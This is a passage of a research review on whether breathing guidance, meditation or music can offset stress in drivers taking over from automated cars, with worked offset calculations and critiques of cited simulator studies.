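### How to measure recovery

The offset is the share of the stress-caused loss that regulation recovers. If *D* is a group's average lane deviation after the takeover, then

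$$\text{offset}=\frac{D_{\text{stress}}-D_{\text{stress with guidance}}}{D_{\text{stress}}-D_{\text{no stress}}}$$

The table gives invented results for three groups of drivers who did the same task before the request.

| Group (invented figures) | Anxiety before the request (scale of 20 to 80) | Lane deviation after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No stress | 32 | 30 cm |
| Stress | 52 | 40 cm |
| Stress with guidance | 40 | 34 cm |

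Stress adds 10 centimetres and guidance removes 6 of them, so the offset is 60%. An offset of zero would mean guidance made no difference, and a negative offset would mean guided drivers did worse than stressed drivers without guidance. An offset above 100% would mean guided drivers were steadier than drivers who were never stressed, which would suggest that guidance did more than remove stress.

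Suppose a second guide calms drivers just as well, but they are still counting their breaths when the takeover request comes. Being calmer reduces their lane deviation by 6 centimetres, as before, but counting increases it by 9. Their lane deviation is 40 − 6 + 9 = 43 centimetres, so the offset is −30%. Their anxiety is 40, as with the first guide, so both guides remove 60% of the anxiety that stress added. A researcher who measured only anxiety would rate the two guides as equally good.

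There are signs of such a trade-off in the study by Riedl and colleagues, where the students who used the breathing app became less anxious but then reacted more slowly in an attention test. A guide could also improve one part of the takeover and worsen another. If it offset 60% of the lane deviation but delayed the driver's first input by 0.3 seconds, a car at 120 km/h would travel another 10 metres before the driver acted. Researchers should therefore calculate separate offsets for takeover time and takeover quality.

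Studies also need to account for the few minutes' rest that a driver gets while doing a breathing exercise between tasks, since some of her stress would have faded anyway. A fourth group of stressed drivers should rest for the same length of time without guidance. If their lane deviation was 37 centimetres, rest alone would explain half of the 6-centimetre improvement, and the breathing itself would have an offset of only 30%.

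Even a fairly large experiment would estimate the offset imprecisely, because it is a ratio of two uncertain differences. With 40 drivers in each of the three groups and a standard deviation of 12 centimetres within groups, the 95% confidence interval for an estimated offset of 60% would run from about 10% to 118%. Narrowing the interval to about 20 percentage points on either side would require around 210 drivers per group. If stress hardly affected the takeover, the offset would be meaningless, because its denominator, the effect of stress, would be close to zero.

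### Slow breathing at the wheel

Béquet, Jallais and colleagues (2024), in *Road to serenity*, tested breathing guidance on 85 people, many more than in any of the earlier experiments with vibrating seats. The guidance used touch to set a slow breathing rhythm. The researchers studied it at different levels of stress and collected physiological, behavioural and subjective data.

Participants could follow the rhythm and adjust their breathing while driving, but they differed in whether they felt it helped. They also differed in how efficiently they used the technique, which was related to how much attention it took and to factors linked to how critical they judged the situation to be.

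The researchers looked for these differences with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome, such as finding the guidance helpful, change with a person's characteristics. The characteristics they considered included driving habits, driving behaviour and personality. With many characteristics and only 85 people, some links can easily arise by chance. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people with the rarer outcome for each characteristic in the model. If the participants had split evenly between helped and not helped, the model could have included about four characteristics under this rule.

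A link between personality and how much people feel the guidance helped is also hard to interpret, because only people who used the guidance can rate how well it worked. A trait that predicts favourable ratings may make people calmer during the guidance, or may just make them rate it more generously.

The abstract of *Road to serenity* mentions no takeover request and gives no results for lane keeping, speed or braking. The study therefore supports the claim that people can breathe slowly while driving, but it can't be used to calculate how much this would offset the effects of stress on a takeover. Its finding on attention also suggests that a driver who has to concentrate hard on the breathing rhythm may get the least relief from it and be the least ready to look up when the request comes.

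Béquet did this work for his doctorate, which he completed in 2023. His CV, published by ICT (2024), the Catholic university in Toulouse where he teaches, also lists a 2022 conference abstract on whether a wearable breathing guide is suitable for regulating stress in autonomous driving. Judging by its title, the abstract is more relevant to Level 3 cars than *Road to serenity* is. The CV also lists a 2023 conference paper on breathing biofeedback and individual characteristics. Neither title mentions takeovers, and the CV gives no findings for either.

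### Relaxing before the drive

Drivers could also relax before they set off, which would avoid any distraction on the road. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2022), in *Carrying a passenger and relaxation before driving*, tested this with 60 students in a simulator. For ten minutes, half listened to a guided mindfulness meditation and the other half to a Sherlock Holmes audiobook. After a five-minute practice drive, all the students drove manually for ten minutes on a motorway with roadworks but no traffic. Half drove alone and half with an actor as a passenger, whom they believed to be another participant. The researchers expected the passenger to cause stress, because being watched during a task can be stressful.

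The analysis covered 55 students. Those with a passenger had higher skin conductance while driving. Meditation had no significant effect on mood, or on skin conductance, heart rate or breathing rate while driving.

The experiment was a weak test of relaxation, so the result doesn't show that relaxation is useless. The meditation barely relaxed people. Their breathing slowed during it, but the difference from the audiobook group was only borderline significant (p = 0.06), and neither heart rate nor skin conductance differed. Sitting still and listening to a story is fairly relaxing too. The passenger didn't worsen people's mood, so there may have been little distress to relieve. Any effect of the meditation also had to last through the practice drive.

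Meteier and colleagues nevertheless argue that some effect did carry over. They trained computer models to tell from bodily signals during the drive whether a student had meditated. The best model was right 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, because they tried three types of model on each of seven combinations of signals, and the highest of that many scores will often look good by chance. The best scores for the other six combinations ranged from 42% to 64%. Even a reliable difference would show only that meditation had affected the body, not that it had improved anyone's driving. The study didn't assess driving quality or include a takeover.

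People may benefit more if they relax after the stressor. Meteier and colleagues cite an experiment by Borchardt and Zoccola in which beginners meditated after a stressful experience. Their skin conductance fell faster and their mood improved. Their situation was closer to that of a driver who has just ended a hostile call, although they were not driving.

Calm may not be the best state for taking over. In the simulator study, positive mood fell in both groups during the ten quiet minutes and rose again during the drive, perhaps because the students had been bored. In the film experiment by Du and colleagues, drivers who felt happy and excited took over most smoothly.

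*Understanding and Regulating Happy and Sad Emotional States in Driving Through Music* reports that happy music made sad drivers happier and improved their driving. This is the clearest sign that regulating an emotion can improve driving as well as mood. However, sadness usually involves low arousal, so a remedy for it may not suit a driver who is agitated after an argument. The improvement in driving also does not show that music would help drivers take over from automation.

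### Who benefits

In *Subtle interactions for distress regulation* (2022), by Béquet, Hidalgo-Muñoz and colleagues, participants played a challenging game while a device on the wrist imitated their heartbeat at a slower pace than the real one. The device clearly made people feel more relaxed only if they scored highest in neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, and in extraversion.

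Neurotic people may have benefited more because they were more stressed to begin with. The role of extraversion is harder to explain. Because the benefit was subjective, the same people may also have been more willing to report a change. A new experiment could test the pattern by predicting it in advance and comparing the slow heartbeat vibration with an equally noticeable one that has no calming rhythm.

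If the link with neuroticism holds, the device might help the drivers who need it most. *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* linked emotional instability, another name for neuroticism, to how drivers controlled the car's sideways movement. Research reviewed in *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) indicates that the effect is harmful, because emotionally unstable drivers moved sideways faster after taking over and turned more sharply. But nobody has yet shown that the device's slow heartbeat on the wrist makes these drivers steer more gently.

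An average can be misleading when drivers respond differently. Suppose that guidance reduces lane deviation by 12 centimetres for a quarter of drivers and increases it by 2 centimetres for the rest. The average is a reduction of 1.5 centimetres, although three drivers in four are worse off. If a carmaker could identify the drivers who benefit, it could offer guidance only to them and avoid making the others worse.

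It would be difficult to identify which drivers would benefit from the guidance. Béquet has co-authored a paper on predicting personality from bodily signals and driving behaviour, but many drivers would object to a car that assessed their personality. It would be simpler to let drivers try the guidance and switch it off if they dislike it. However, how much drivers feel the guidance helps can differ from how much it improves their driving. In the second experiment on music and driving, which had 16 participants, those with more musical sophistication kept a steadier distance from the car ahead when the music was meant to make them happier. Asking drivers which music they enjoy might not reveal such a difference.

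### A breath can take longer than the warning

A 10-second breath takes longer than the 5-second warning in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* or the 8 seconds drivers had to regain control in *Highly automated driving*.

Breathing guidance has to come before the takeover request, preferably in a pause between tasks, because drivers can't freely control their breathing while talking. But the need for a takeover is hard to predict. For example, a broken-down lorry may appear twenty seconds into the pause or not at all.

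A car can predict some takeovers, such as one at an exit five minutes ahead. It could offer a breathing exercise four minutes before the exit and end it well before the takeover request. In the experiment by Paredes and colleagues, drivers were still breathing more slowly in the two minutes after the guidance stopped, so some of the effect could last until the exit. But a car that can predict a takeover can also announce it early, which makes the takeover easier for every driver and leaves less need for breathing guidance.

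It is unclear whether the benefit of a stress-regulation exercise would last until an unexpected takeover. If the benefit fades within a few minutes, the car would have to repeat the exercise throughout the drive, and many drivers would probably turn the feature off.

Laborde and colleagues, in *Psychophysiological effects of slow paced breathing at six cycles*, compared slow breathing with and without a display of people's own bodily signals. Among their 112 participants, the display affected how pleasant people felt, but not how aroused or stressed they felt. A car could therefore keep the exercise simple by leaving out the display, which would give the driver one more thing to look at.

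### What the car would have to detect

Guidance has to start before anything unusual appears on the road, so something else has to trigger it. Signs of stress in the driver could be that trigger. In their 2020 review, Béquet and colleagues described stress detection in driving as well developed. But detecting that a driver is aroused now is easier than predicting whether she will still be stressed when a takeover request comes.

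Existing breathing guides respond to a simpler signal. The system by Lee and colleagues, for example, starts when a driver breathes faster than a personal target. This is reasonable if fast breathing is the problem, but it detects stressful calls poorly because talking changes breathing even in a friendly conversation. The car would have to wait until the call ended to get a usable reading.

Detection experiments can also make stress look easier to recognise than it is. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), every participant first drove freely, then faced the stressors and then recovered. The paper points out that this fixed order makes the effects of stress hard to separate from anything else that changes steadily over a session. For example, skin conductance might drift upwards as people sit in a warm simulator, and a model could learn to recognise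 the later part of the session instead of stress. In a real car, such a model might trigger a breathing exercise after half an hour of driving, whether or not the driver was stressed.

The car also needs a signal for when to end the breathing guidance. It can't use breathing rate, because the guidance changes that directly, or heart rate variability, which slow breathing raises even in people who are still upset. The car could end the guidance, wait until the driver was breathing normally and measure heart rate variability again, but a usable RMSSD reading would then take at least another 30 seconds, during which a takeover request could come.

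False alarms matter because guidance could worsen the driving of people who aren't stressed, for example by making them drowsy. In the earlier example based on the accuracy of Liu's best model, the car correctly flagged 44 stressed drivers and wrongly flagged 114 others. If guidance reduced lane deviation by 6 centimetres for each of the 44, the total gain would be 264 centimetres. An increase of about 2.3 centimetres for each of the 114 would cancel that gain. Adding up centimetres is a crude way to assess safety, since a large deviation in one car is more dangerous than small ones in many. Still, the example shows why researchers also need to test the guidance on drivers who aren't stressed.

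A car could offer the exercise after every long call, without trying to detect stress, and let the driver decide whether to do it. She knows whether the call upset her, which no sensor can detect reliably. But she might refuse when she is most agitated, or not realise how tense she is.

### Earlier endings, longer warnings and adaptive requests

A carmaker could also make the takeover easier without regulating the driver's stress, for example by ending the secondary task sooner. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a driving simulation and brain scans to study a monitoring request that came 30 seconds in advance. Such a request lets a driver put her tablet away and start watching the road before she has to steer.

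Ending the task early should help with both workload and stress, even if only indirectly. The driver would have time to notice the van coming up behind her, even if she was still angry with her manager. A breathing exercise would not make her aware of the van. However, a car at 120 km/h travels a kilometre in 30 seconds, which is usually further than its own sensors can detect. It would need a map, or information from other vehicles, to identify the hazard that early.

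Longer warnings have the same limitation. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which some drivers were allowed to sleep, the car announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5. A driver could take three slow breaths in that time, but it would be better spent looking at the road. A driver who had just used a breathing guide with sound might also mistake the alarm for part of the exercise, since a guide that sets 5 seconds for breathing in and 5 for breathing out has the same rhythm.

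There is better evidence for longer warnings than for breathing guidance, at least up to a point. According to the research reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers with more time control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents, but the benefit levels off once the time budget is long enough. They therefore propose that the car adapt the time budget to the situation:

$$\text{time budget}=\text{predicted takeover time}+\text{buffer}$$

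The buffer is the time the driver has left after her first deliberate input. If stress mainly makes drivers less steady and hardly delays their first input, as the takeover experiments suggest, the car should give a stressed driver a longer buffer. The car would still have to detect the stress, but if it mistook a calm driver for a stressed one, she would only get a few extra seconds.

Traffic may be a better basis for adapting the time budget than the driver's state. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times that Körber and colleagues (2016) found for younger and older drivers, with and without a phone conversation, at three levels of traffic. The conversation added an average of 0.15 seconds across the six comparisons, while dense traffic added 0.95 seconds compared with light traffic. A car can also count nearby vehicles without attaching a sensor to the driver. However, the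 phone conversations weren't designed to be upsetting, and the figures cover only takeover time, so stress could still affect how well drivers steer afterwards.

In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) studied adaptive takeover requests in two simulator experiments. In one, 37 people received warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. In the other, 29 people saw the warning either in their line of sight on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The researchers recommend longer warnings for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings.

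The second recommendation goes beyond what the experiments tested. The study that varied the length of the warning contained no hazards, so a driver could safely wait until the countdown ran out. In the study with hazards, drivers always had 7 seconds of warning. So neither study could show that a shorter warning helps when something is blocking the road. Gomaa and colleagues also adapted the requests to mental workload and the surroundings rather than to stress.

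A car could combine these measures with breathing guidance, but tests should first show that the guidance adds a benefit. An experiment could compare stressed drivers who do a breathing exercise and then get a 7-second warning with stressed drivers who rest for the same amount of time and then get a 10-second warning. If the second group controlled the car as well as the first, a carmaker would have little reason to install a breathing guide for takeovers that the car can announce three seconds earlier.
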